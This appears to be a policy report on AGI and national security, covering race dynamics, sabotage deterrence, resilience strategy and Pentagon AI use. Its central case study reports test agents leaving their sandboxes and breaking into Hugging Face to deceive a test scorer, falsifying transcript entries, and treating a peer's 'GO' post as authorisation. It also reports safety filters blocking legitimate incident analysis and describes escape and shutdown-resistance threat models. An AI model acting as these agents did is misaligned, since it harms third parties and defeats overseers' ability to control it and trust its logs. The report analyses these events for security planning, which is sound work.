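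This problem may arise before the others. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) expects the risks of weapons proliferation and loss of control to grow as systems get better at reasoning and acting on their own, and does not tie them to a single milestone. A model could be a good chemistry tutor while still unable to do most office jobs.

The number of copies of an AI affects how much damage it could do by acting on its own more than how likely it is to do so. Mitre imagines an AI with advanced programming skills that escapes from its developer's computers, pursues aims its designers did not intend and resists being turned off. A single escaped copy needs a server to run on, and the server's owner can shut it down. A million copies already running throughout a country's banks, ministries and power companies would be much harder to remove, partly because those organisations would have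 come to depend on them. The copies would probably all share the same dangerous tendency. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, though that falls far short of resisting a whole government.

Instability between states depends on what each government believes about the other's workforce. If Chinese officials heard that an American company would switch on its million programmers next month, they would have a reason to act this month, even if the model later proved disappointing. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, focuses on such preventive attacks, which he considers the path to conflict most relevant to the AGI race. The attacker might bomb a data center, sabotage its power supply, corrupt a model or assassinate researchers.

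A RAND report models the race mathematically as a choice each country makes between speeding up and holding back. According to RAND's newsletter of December 2025, the study found that the two countries could face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. To use invented scores, suppose a country gets 4 points if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Racing gives it 4 points instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

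Suppose both governments decide that a rushed AGI would be dangerous even for the winner, so that racing alone is worth only 2 points. Holding back then scores higher than racing, as long as the other side also holds back. Each government still has to be sure that the other will, because being left behind scores 0. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, points out that being sure is especially hard with advanced AI. A country that breaks an ordinary treaty can expect other countries to punish it, but one that breaks a treaty on superintelligence might become too powerful to punish.

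Experts disagree about whether a faster race would be more dangerous. In the same RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows what the other has, and that a quick, open race could shorten it. Miles Brundage argues that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Brundage's argument is stronger when the workforce can grow overnight, because a fast race would settle whether human-level AI is possible, but each side would still have to guess how many copies the other was running, and on what.

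### When a remedy makes another problem worse

Mitre gave the government fairly modest advice. In his spoken remarks, he recommended that officials learn what current AI can do, let military operators experiment with it on adequate computers, and plan for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. The larger measures are more difficult because progress on one problem can set back another. Mitre has stressed this himself, according to NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025).

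Suppose testers discover that a new model can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. The US government orders every company with such a model to move it into one of three guarded data centers, where only cleared staff may use it. The order keeps amateurs from using the models, but it also shuts out Chinese analysts, who used to rent American models and test them. They can no longer tell what the newest models can do, and when they see soldiers outside the buildings, they may conclude that a million AI programmers inside are looking for flaws in Chinese networks. The three data centers are also far better targets than the thirty that used to do the same work. If the government instead published the models' weights to reassure Beijing, amateurs could again get help making biological weapons.

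One way to ease this conflict is to let rivals check what the chips are doing without letting them use the models. Brundage suggests that a country could account for how it used most of its computing power, leaving only a small amount unexplained. This is possible in principle because a chip can do only a limited number of operations per second. For AI workers, though, the unexplained part would have to be very small. If inspectors could account for 90% of the computing at Colossus 2, the other 10% would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than two million workers of GPT-5's quality.

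### Why a capability may not become power

All five problems assume that an impressive AI would have large effects on the world. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) examines this assumption for the United States and China. The report, which Jacob Stokes wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, takes AGI as given and asks how it could change the two countries' relative power. He proposes five mechanisms:

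- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- more control over the world's information
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control
- the political effects that follow from AGI

Three of these resemble problems on Mitre and Predd's list. The main additions are information and politics. Politics could easily weaken the country that builds AGI first. If a million AI programmers put a million human programmers out of work, the government might spend the next few years dealing with strikes and angry voters. CNAS recommends cushioning AGI's effects on society before they damage its cohesion.

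Stokes argues that a country with AGI would still have to convert it into wealth, power and influence, and that doing so could sometimes be unworkable. The AI has to be able to do specific, valuable tasks, and do them cost-effectively compared with the alternatives.

If the US Navy had Mitre's million programmers rewrite the software that schedules ship repairs, they might finish in a week. The new schedules would be better, but the shipyards would have no more dry docks or welders, so the Navy might get only a few more ships back to sea each year. The programmers would also cost about $10 billion a year at GPT-5's list price, and considerably more if the Navy needed a better model. The Navy could probably repair more ships by spending that money on dry docks.

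Fearon describes a similar difficulty with weapons. Suppose an AI has a good idea for making swarms of drones work together. Setting up factories and production lines would take many small decisions, and the armed forces would have to make many more before they could use the drones in battle. The people involved want different things and don't tell one another everything they know. An AI might help them share information, but it cannot remove their conflicts of interest, such as those of a general who commands tanks and would lose some of his budget to drones.

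Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that competition in war makes armed forces adapt to each other, which limits the easy victories available to even a perfect intelligence. For example, if a country employs 100,000 AI analysts to find mobile missile launchers, its rival can buy inflatable decoys.

Stokes's report is "informed speculation", as CNAS acknowledges, so it gives reasons why conversion might fail but doesn't show how often it would. A country could waste most of its AI workers on projects like the ship schedules and still gain a great deal from the few projects that succeeded. Success is most likely in jobs where the finished product is software. A tool for breaking into computers needs no factory, and its owner can use it the day it is ready. Mitre's example is therefore a good one, because a million programmers would be a more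 immediate security problem than a million equally talented chemists or engineers, whose designs someone would still have to build.

CNAS divides the future into four phases, in which the United States and China both pursue AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. It warns that the phases could blur together if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. It also finds that AGI matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, though it is becoming a higher priority for Beijing. It recommends an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from building AGI, and preparations to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

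### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would make such intervention the basis of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. They might secretly spoil a training run or, at the extreme, physically damage data centers. The prospect of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying. The strategy combines this threat with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to stay competitive in AI.

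IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that sabotage will stop the United States from building superintelligence alone from the view that people should welcome this arrangement because it would make both countries advance slowly and safely. A government could accept the prediction but dislike the policy, in which case it would want to protect its own data centers from sabotage without threatening anyone else's.

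In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Michael Mazarr doubts that two rival countries could credibly threaten to attack each other's AI sites, because neither could hit hundreds of sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He also argues that neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious threshold at which to strike. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could also prevent the attack. Meanwhile, both sides would watch each other with near paranoia and might easily misread what they saw.

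He adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it relies on striking first. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither superpower could gain from striking first when the other would still have enough weapons to retaliate.

The objection about hundreds of sites is weaker against covert sabotage. A spy can corrupt the data for one important training run without a missile strike, and the victim may take months to discover why the model is bad. But secret sabotage does little to deter the next project unless the victim learns who did it. It would also probably only delay the current project, because a well-funded developer can fix the data and start again.

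Observing a rival's progress is a more serious difficulty, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* makes it the main objection. It is even harder to overcome if the goal is to prevent a large workforce of human-level AI. While a model is in training, a saboteur can concentrate on a few large sites. Once the model is finished, its owner can copy the weights to dozens of data centers, and the 67,000 H100-equivalents needed for a million workers could be spread across them. The saboteur therefore has to act during training, before anybody can know how good the model will be, so a government might start a war over a model that turned out to be only a slight improvement.

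Delaney thinks that a country which built superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. If so, its rivals would have strong reasons to take risks to prevent it, and they would also have reasons to rush. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a very large first-mover advantage would push each side to launch an unfinished and unsafe system just to stop the other from launching first. The threat of sabotage could make this worse, because a developer who expects an attack has a reason to finish before it happens.

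China might not want to sabotage American AI development. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the Americans build AGI first and then copy it, expecting China to be better at putting it to use. In that case, they would want spies inside the American companies, but destroying the data centers would ruin the plan.

### Riding out the transition

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) sets out RAND's main alternative. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry resilient and to develop ways of countering an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The name recalls the Cold War, when planners wanted nuclear forces that could ride out a surprise attack and still reply. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes and to leave the country's leaders with as many options as possible,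 rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Mueller had already set out the defensive part in his 2025 chapter. A country can intercept attacks, hide its important sites, strengthen them against damage, and build enough duplicates to survive the loss of any one site. It needs different measures to protect a data center from missiles, a program from hackers and a researcher from assassins. All these measures make an attack less likely to succeed, so a rival has less reason to try. Because they do not depend on threats or promises, they work even if the rival doubts everything Washington says.

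If China got a million top programmers six months before the United States did, a country following Rideout would expect many of its computers to fail. Its power companies would have practised running the grid by telephone and hand-operated switches, and its armed forces would have radios that did not depend on the affected networks. American AI workers would be less capable than China's, but there might be many more of them, since American companies own far more chips. They could spend the six months finding and repairing flaws. China's programmers would do a lot of damage but would not give China lasting control.

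The United States has seven or eight times as many chips as China, perhaps more, so it would have the larger workforce if both had equally good models. China would then have to hold out against a workforce several times the size of its own. It may therefore have more use for this kind of strategy than the United States, for which RAND wrote it.

Cost is a large objection. Mueller acknowledged in 2025 that a country pays for most defences in advance, that heavy security can slow its own AI research, and that protecting some targets may achieve little if an enemy can attack the others. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience as part of competing well, which makes sense for a long contest. A company that loses its only large data center loses far more time than it would have spent building a spare. But managers under pressure to release a model this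 quarter may still put off the spare until next year.

An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises two further objections. The first is that Rideout criticises deterrence by sabotage for relying on uncertain intelligence, yet also relies on it to spot dangerous uses of AI early enough to counter them. This objection is only partly fair, because a new kind of drone has to appear in factories and exercises, where satellites may detect it, and a government that notices it late loses some time but does not start a war by mistake. The objection is stronger for cyber weapons, which may leave no sign until somebody uses them.

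The review's other objection is that AI might improve itself so quickly that a country relying on resilience to get through the first months would emerge too far behind to catch up. Whether a human-level workforce would cause this depends largely on whether a million AI researchers could produce much better AI without waiting for more chips and slow experiments. If they could, a lead of six months might be decisive. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small steps and unevenly across fields, which would leave time to respond. He proposes a strategy similar to Rideout that adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence, and enough investment in AI to avoid falling badly behind.

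Belief in a decisive lead could cause trouble even if no country ever gained one. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that participants in RAND's exercises with invented AGI crises favoured more aggressive responses when they believed in a first-mover advantage. China might also see American hardening as preparation for an attack, much as Russia has distrusted American missile defences. Some parts of Rideout are less likely to cause alarm. Few foreign governments would feel threatened if American hospitals and water companies installed software patches on time, and those patches would be worth having against ordinary criminals even if nobody ever built a million AI programmers.

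## Many agents acting together: the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents and had not told them to attack anyone. This is the best-documented case of a large group of AI agents acting against a real target. RAND's exercises use invented cyber crises, but in this case investigators could read what the agents wrote to each other.

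OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside account the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, whose estimates Karnofsky had used, work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI research group. The three spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

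### From a test to an attack

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. In its test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a specified flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated virtual computer. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for dangerous hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability.

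Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. But the agents rarely gave up. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

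Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on. Agents had been leaving each other notes on a shared software service since May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that staff did not need to stop it. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked out the shared service. OpenAI repaired it, wiping the old messages in the process, and resumed testing on 7 July.

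The table sets the agents' progress beside the response, using dates from OpenAI and Wijk and colleagues.

| July 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Began the test, in groups totalling tens of thousands | OpenAI approved the restart |
| 8 | Set up a new message board | |
| 10 | Shared working logins for Hugging Face | |
| 11 | Attacked Hugging Face and ran commands on its servers | |
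| 12 | Gained control of several groups of servers; many agents then stopped | |
| 13 | Made their last significant attacks on Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in |
| 19 | Gained control of a group of OpenAI's own servers | OpenAI received an alert and investigated |
| 20 | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, along with some private data. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of the attack, which covers the roughly 17,600 actions it could recover. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, told readers that the attacker "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

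The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of finding records that showed how their test was scored. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the specified flaw. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their flags on the first night. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the attack did not improve their scores.

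Hundreds of agents acted on this false assumption. It was hard to correct because the test shut each agent down after it submitted an answer, so none could tell the others that the simple method had worked.

### Organisation without an order

The message board began when one agent asked for help with an impossible task. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

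The agents soon divided up the work. The first agent passed its notes to another with the same task and much more computing time left, and the second agent began assigning work. It wrote in its reasoning that it should build a way to delegate and "not own everything". While active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Wijk and colleagues found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with the second agent, sometimes through intermediaries. Other agents took charge when the attack on Hugging Face started. Some searched for flaws, some looked for logins, and some mainly coordinated the rest.

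The agents also developed rules that let an agent mark a shared resource with HOLD to stop others from changing it, or VETO another agent's plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. Another kept blocking other agents' work and ignored their requests to pause. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 had posted keys by the end of 13 July.

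More surprisingly, some agents gave up their own chance of passing. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little computing time left and pressed them to try experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but might teach the group something. A military planner might welcome workers that give up their own task when a colleague asks, but the request might come from an impostor.

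No person ordered any of this, but OpenAI had trained its models to divide work among themselves when they had a tool for it, and it thinks the habit carried over to agents without the tool. A government that trained AI workers to cooperate might get the same result without intending it.

Some agents objected. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and left. Another stopped because it had no permission to attack an outside company, but when a fellow agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and continued. Refusals did not slow the group much, and more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack started joined in. An enemy who could post a message like GO on such a board might be able to command part of the workforce.

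It is hard to tell how much the number of agents contributed to the attack, partly because nobody has run the same test with ten agents, or with 1,200 that could not communicate. One agent found the Hugging Face logins and the first way to read files from the company's servers, and another was the first to run commands there. Having many agents made it more likely that at least one would find a way in, and the message board let hundreds of others use the discovery within hours. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone, but they could not determine how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

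The end of the attack also leaves open whether the group depended on its leaders. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators had identified as the main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. Losing the coordinators might explain the drop, but many ordinary members had stopped too, and the attack had not produced what the agents were looking for.

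### Nine days to identify the attacker

In under 13 hours on a weekend, the agents went from running commands on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling several groups of servers. Hugging Face shut them out on the Monday. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI model that sorts its security alerts helped flag the break-in, and the company used AI agents to analyse the attack's records in hours instead of the usual days.

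That analysis nearly stalled because the commercial models Hugging Face tried first had safety filters that blocked the work. The filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines. A government security agency could run into the same refusals in the middle of a crisis, so it would be wise to install a suitable model beforehand.

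OpenAI was much slower, identifying its own agents nine days after the attack began. Some of that delay was by choice, because OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many other agents but had not applied it to this test. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, though OpenAI improved the monitoring already knowing what had happened. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and in June the people on call had let the test continue. Staff must now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

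For several days, nobody knew who was responsible. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not which model they used. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still identified the attacker only as an AI agent framework.

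The answer came that day, partly by accident. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face logins among files that their agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the attacker had stolen them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). The name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's records. The two companies traced the attack by sharing what they had found, which two hostile governments would be unlikely to do.

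The doubt would have been more dangerous if the agents had belonged to a Chinese company. American officials would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders steal passwords and private code from an American company, and many would have assumed that Beijing had ordered it. China could have truthfully replied that the agents were trying to cheat on a test, but a guilty government could have given the same explanation.

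Even a victim with good records can misread an attacker's purpose. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quotes, concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, found that the agents were more focused on how the scorer worked. The difference is small here, but a government deciding whether to retaliate would want to know whether an intruder in its power grid was gathering information or preparing to cut the power.

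The attacker's own records may also be unreliable. Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, making it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The false entries that investigators found were small tests aimed at the automated scorer. A government that offered its agents' logs as proof of innocence would still have to show that the agents had not altered them.

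In a separate case, an AI agent opened files on the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government received late notice. Until such a notice arrives, a government may not know that anything has happened, or may suspect a foreign intelligence service. The company running the agent may hold the only records that could show what happened, so a government has good reason to set a legal deadline for reporting such incidents.

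### Why a directed workforce would be different

The break-in is weak evidence about what a state could do with a human-level workforce. The agents had shown that they were good at hacking, where a program gives quick and clear feedback, but not that they could do most skilled work. Their judgement was also poor enough that they spent days getting round a check that did not exist.

OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario", in which impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents coincided. It found that the agents' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. An office of ordinary AI workers would therefore be much less likely to launch such attacks, but a state that wanted one could leave those protections out.

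Hugging Face was a fairly exposed target because its business involves processing files that strangers upload. A military network would be harder to enter. But an enemy would choose its target in advance, prepare its tools and try harder to stay hidden, and it would not spend three days on the marking of a test, as these agents did. Seven hundred agents with a clear objective might do much more damage.

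The group was also small. Mitre's million programmers would outnumber the attackers by more than 1,400 to one, so the break-in gives little idea of how so many would work together. With about 1,200 agents on the message board, the main list had already grown so long that they began setting up personal mailboxes. They had posted about 50 messages each. At that rate, a million agents would post more than 50 million messages, too many for any agent to read. Somebody would have to divide the workforce into units and decide what each needed to know, as armies do.

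### What large numbers do to attack and defence

Controlled tests give a better idea of how far one agent can get alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks for AI agents to attack. One, called "The Last Ones", represents a company network with about 20 machines. The agent has to complete 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours.

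AISI reports that in 2026 a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Mythos was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

Even a moderate success rate would be dangerous if an attacker could run many agents. If an attacker sent one agent against each of 1,000 networks like "The Last Ones", and each agent had a 30% chance of success, the attacker could expect to take over about 300 networks. The result of sending ten agents against the same network is harder to predict. If their chances were independent, at least one would succeed 97% of the time. But the agents might all get stuck at the same step, and the first failed attempt might alert the defenders.

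AISI's networks have no defenders, and AISI acknowledges that they also lack defensive software and penalties for setting off alarms. The agent also starts with access to the network. The results show that some models can carry out a long attack when nobody interferes, but not how often they would succeed against a bank whose security team is watching. Ten attempts are also too few to measure any success rate precisely.

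Defenders can also use large numbers of AI workers. A software company can have thousands of them check its code before release, when attackers have not yet seen it, and one repair can then protect every customer. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the company missed. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and the AI workers have a 95% chance of finding each one. They would probably miss about five, and the chance of finding all 100 would be less than 1%. If the chance of finding each flaw rose to 99.9%, they would find all of them about 90% of the time. A good search may not keep a determined attacker out, so the defender gains most from extra workers when they make the search nearly complete.

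This calculation treats each flaw separately, but copies of one model tend to miss the same things. That could help a defender who has the same model as the attacker, since the attacker's copies may miss the same flaws. A defender with an older model would be worse off, because even a hundred times as many copies might not find a flaw that a newer model finds immediately.

Finding flaws helps a defender only if somebody repairs them. After the July incident, OpenAI told JFrog about flaws in the JFrog software its agents had attacked. The release notes for a new version credit OpenAI with reporting eight of them, according to Willison (2026). JFrog could fix all eight in one release, but each customer running the software on their own machines still had to install that release.

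Human limits matter most during installation. Suppose AI workers find and repair 500 flaws in a hospital's software in a month. The hospital's three technicians have to check that each repair does not disrupt patient monitors, then find a time when the wards can manage without the system. If they can install ten repairs a week, they will need nearly a year. Combining repairs into larger updates would save time, but if a large update broke something, the cause would be harder to find. Meanwhile, attackers can learn from a published repair where the flaw was, and they can act faster than the technicians because they do not have to keep the wards running.

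Well-staffed organisations have this problem too. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents gained further control of the company's machines through a recent but publicly known flaw. OpenAI had not fixed it, despite having plenty of engineers and some of the world's best AI models.

AI workers could remove much of the delay by testing repairs on copies of a hospital's system, installing them, and undoing any that caused trouble. But the hospital would have to give them administrator access to its computers, the kind of access that OpenAI's agents could get only by breaking in.

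## What armed forces would do with AI workers: the Pentagon's GenAI.mil

The US armed forces already offer AI to all their staff, mostly for routine work. GenAI.mil is a website where the Pentagon's soldiers, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial AI models for government work. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration has called the Department of War since September 2025, opened the site in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. According to the War Department (2025), staff may enter sensitive but unclassified information, and Gemini checks its answers against Google Search to reduce invented facts.

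ChatGPT and Grok, SpaceXAI's model, have since joined Gemini. The Pentagon wants ChatGPT for document-heavy work, including planning, logistics and administration, according to Lopez in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has told every member of the department to use AI daily and treat it as a teammate. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists the Pentagon's seven suppliers for classified networks: OpenAI, SpaceX, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services.

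### Two million users, but no published results

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in September 2026 that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil. According to MeriTalk, he said "maybe 80,000" people across the whole department had used AI before it opened. The 2 million may be a peak, since *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gives that figure for a single week.

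Stanley's figure of 80,000 is harder to believe, because about 700,000 people had used NIPRGPT, an earlier military chatbot, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Stanley may have counted only regular users. If 700,000 is the fairer comparison, use has roughly tripled, not grown 25-fold as Stanley's figures imply.

The number of prompts is a better measure of how much work the system does than the number of users. Hegseth said in June that 1.3 million people had sent it more than 77 million prompts, AFCEA reports. That is about 59 prompts each in six months, or a little over two a week. The same month, Constantin (2026) reported 1.5 million daily users in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. That seems inconsistent with an average of about 420,000 prompts a day, so the figure probably includes everyone who had ever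 logged in.

Under Epoch AI's assumptions of 4,000 tokens per prompt and 2.7 million tokens per AI worker per day, 420,000 prompts a day amount to roughly 600 human-equivalent workers, in a department of three million people. The true number may be several times higher, because a prompt to an agent can use far more tokens than a question to a chatbot. It would still be tiny compared with the 350,000 workers a state could get from 5% of OpenAI's 2025 capacity.

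Officials mostly describe the benefits through examples. Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Pentagon, said that AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take staff 200, according to DefenseScoop (2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, according to Fortune (2026). If AI saved 195 hours on each, it would free about 270,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 150 full-time staff, minus the time needed to check the drafts, which Michael did not give.

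Staff had also built 100,000 custom agents by April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026). This total counts every agent equally, whether a whole office relies on it or nobody used it after it was made.

No published evaluation shows what GenAI.mil has done for the Pentagon's work. Constantin found in June that the department had disclosed no error rates, accuracy figures or quality assessments. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* covers advice from earlier reviews, not the effects of the new system. Mack Institute's *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* estimates that AI could raise productivity by up to 17%, but this is not a measured gain.

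Some users praise GenAI.mil for writing memos, slides and award nominations, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, while others doubt that it can do much more. Such opinions can mislead because keen users are more likely to give them. When the GSA, which handles buildings and purchasing for the federal government, studied its own chatbot, computer records showed that about 65% of staff had never used it, but only 26% of survey respondents said the same.

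The Pentagon could find out more cheaply by giving a new tool to half of its offices six months before the others. It could then compare how long the two groups took to produce the same reports and how many mistakes reviewers found in them.

### Plans, supplies and contracts

If the Pentagon had 350,000 competent AI workers instead of a popular assistant, a headquarters would first gain an abundance of plans. A staff that now spends two days preparing three options for a general could have 300 by morning, each tested against a simulated enemy. The general would still have time to read only about three, so another AI would have to choose them. Its criteria for a good plan would influence the war more than the other 297 plans.

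Better planning could still matter a great deal. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes military traps, which are moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly several steps later. If one side can reliably see five steps ahead and the other can see seven, the second side can set traps that the first cannot detect. A little more computing power could then produce a sudden advantage. In a real war, though, the seventh step may depend on whether a bridge is still standing, and more computing power cannot establish that unless someone has checked.

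Armed forces also have to be able to use the advice. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary interviewed for the OpenAI paper, compared those that cannot absorb AI to a man sitting before a feast with his jaw wired shut.

Commanders' attention would be even scarcer if both sides planned with AI. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, tried this on a small scale by having Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini react to one another's moves in strategy scenarios. He expects AI strategists to trade dozens of moves a day, and found that even models aware of the risk of escalation could be drawn towards conflict. At forty moves a day, a president approving each one would have to decide every 36 minutes, day and night. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal, since he tried only a few scenarios and models. His worry is still plausible, because a leader who pauses to think may fear that the other side's AI will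 keep moving.

In logistics, AI workers could track every spare part, predict which trucks will break down and reroute convoys within minutes, but supplies would still run out. An army that has 10,000 missiles and fires 500 a day runs out in 20 days. If perfect planning let it do the same damage with 400 a day, the stock would last 25 days. The extra five days could decide a battle, but after that the army would need a factory to make more missiles, with machinery, explosives and people trained to handle them.

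The factory also needs orders, which only Congress can fund. The White House has asked Congress for exemptions in the next temporary budget so that it can buy more munitions, according to a news item beside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. An AI worker could write that request in a minute, but this wouldn't make Congress vote any sooner.

Contracting looks like a better use for AI workers, because so much of it is paperwork. Stanley says the Pentagon is already running a pilot to speed up contracting. AI workers could draft tenders, compare bids and check invoices. But companies would have AI workers too, so a tender that used to attract ten bids might attract 200 well-written ones, and officials would then need AI to keep up.

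Writing documents is only part of the difficulty of procurement. Officials from several departments, including Defense, told GAO, Congress's audit office, that when they buy AI they have trouble finding experts, defining what they need and testing products early. AI workers could supply some of the expertise, but they could not make the military services agree on what to buy or create a second supplier of rocket motors.

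### Software and the people who test it

A program needs approval before it can run on a military network. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is testing agents that do part of the approval work, and Stanley expects them to take over writing the compliance documents that people now type by hand.

If other agents then read those documents, approval could take an afternoon, but it would mean less, because an engineer writing 200 pages about a program's security sometimes notices a vulnerability, and an official who signs knows whom to blame if something goes wrong. The Pentagon would need tests that attack the program itself, which AI workers could run in large numbers.

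Tests on real equipment are much harder to scale up. AI workers might write a new version of a fighter's software every week, while the test squadron has only enough aircraft and pilots to test four a year. Simulators would catch many faults, but some appear only when a hot aircraft turns hard with a real missile under its wing. Crews also need time to learn each version, so a pilot who has practised for months with one display may not want a better one just before a war.

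### Cheap attempts at hard problems

Weapons research could change more than any of these, because a single discovery can make years of planning obsolete. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that AI makes it practical to try thousands of unlikely ideas. They wrote the paper for Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons.

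Their example is codebreaking. A team of six mathematicians, each earning $20,000 a month, costs about $1.4 million a year. In that time the team might at best produce one promising new way to factor large numbers, which would break many codes. They estimate that AI agents could invent and test a thousand methods in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At about 30 cents an attempt, the AI is nearly 5 million times cheaper per attempt than the team, so it would be worth using even if each attempt were a million times less likely to succeed.

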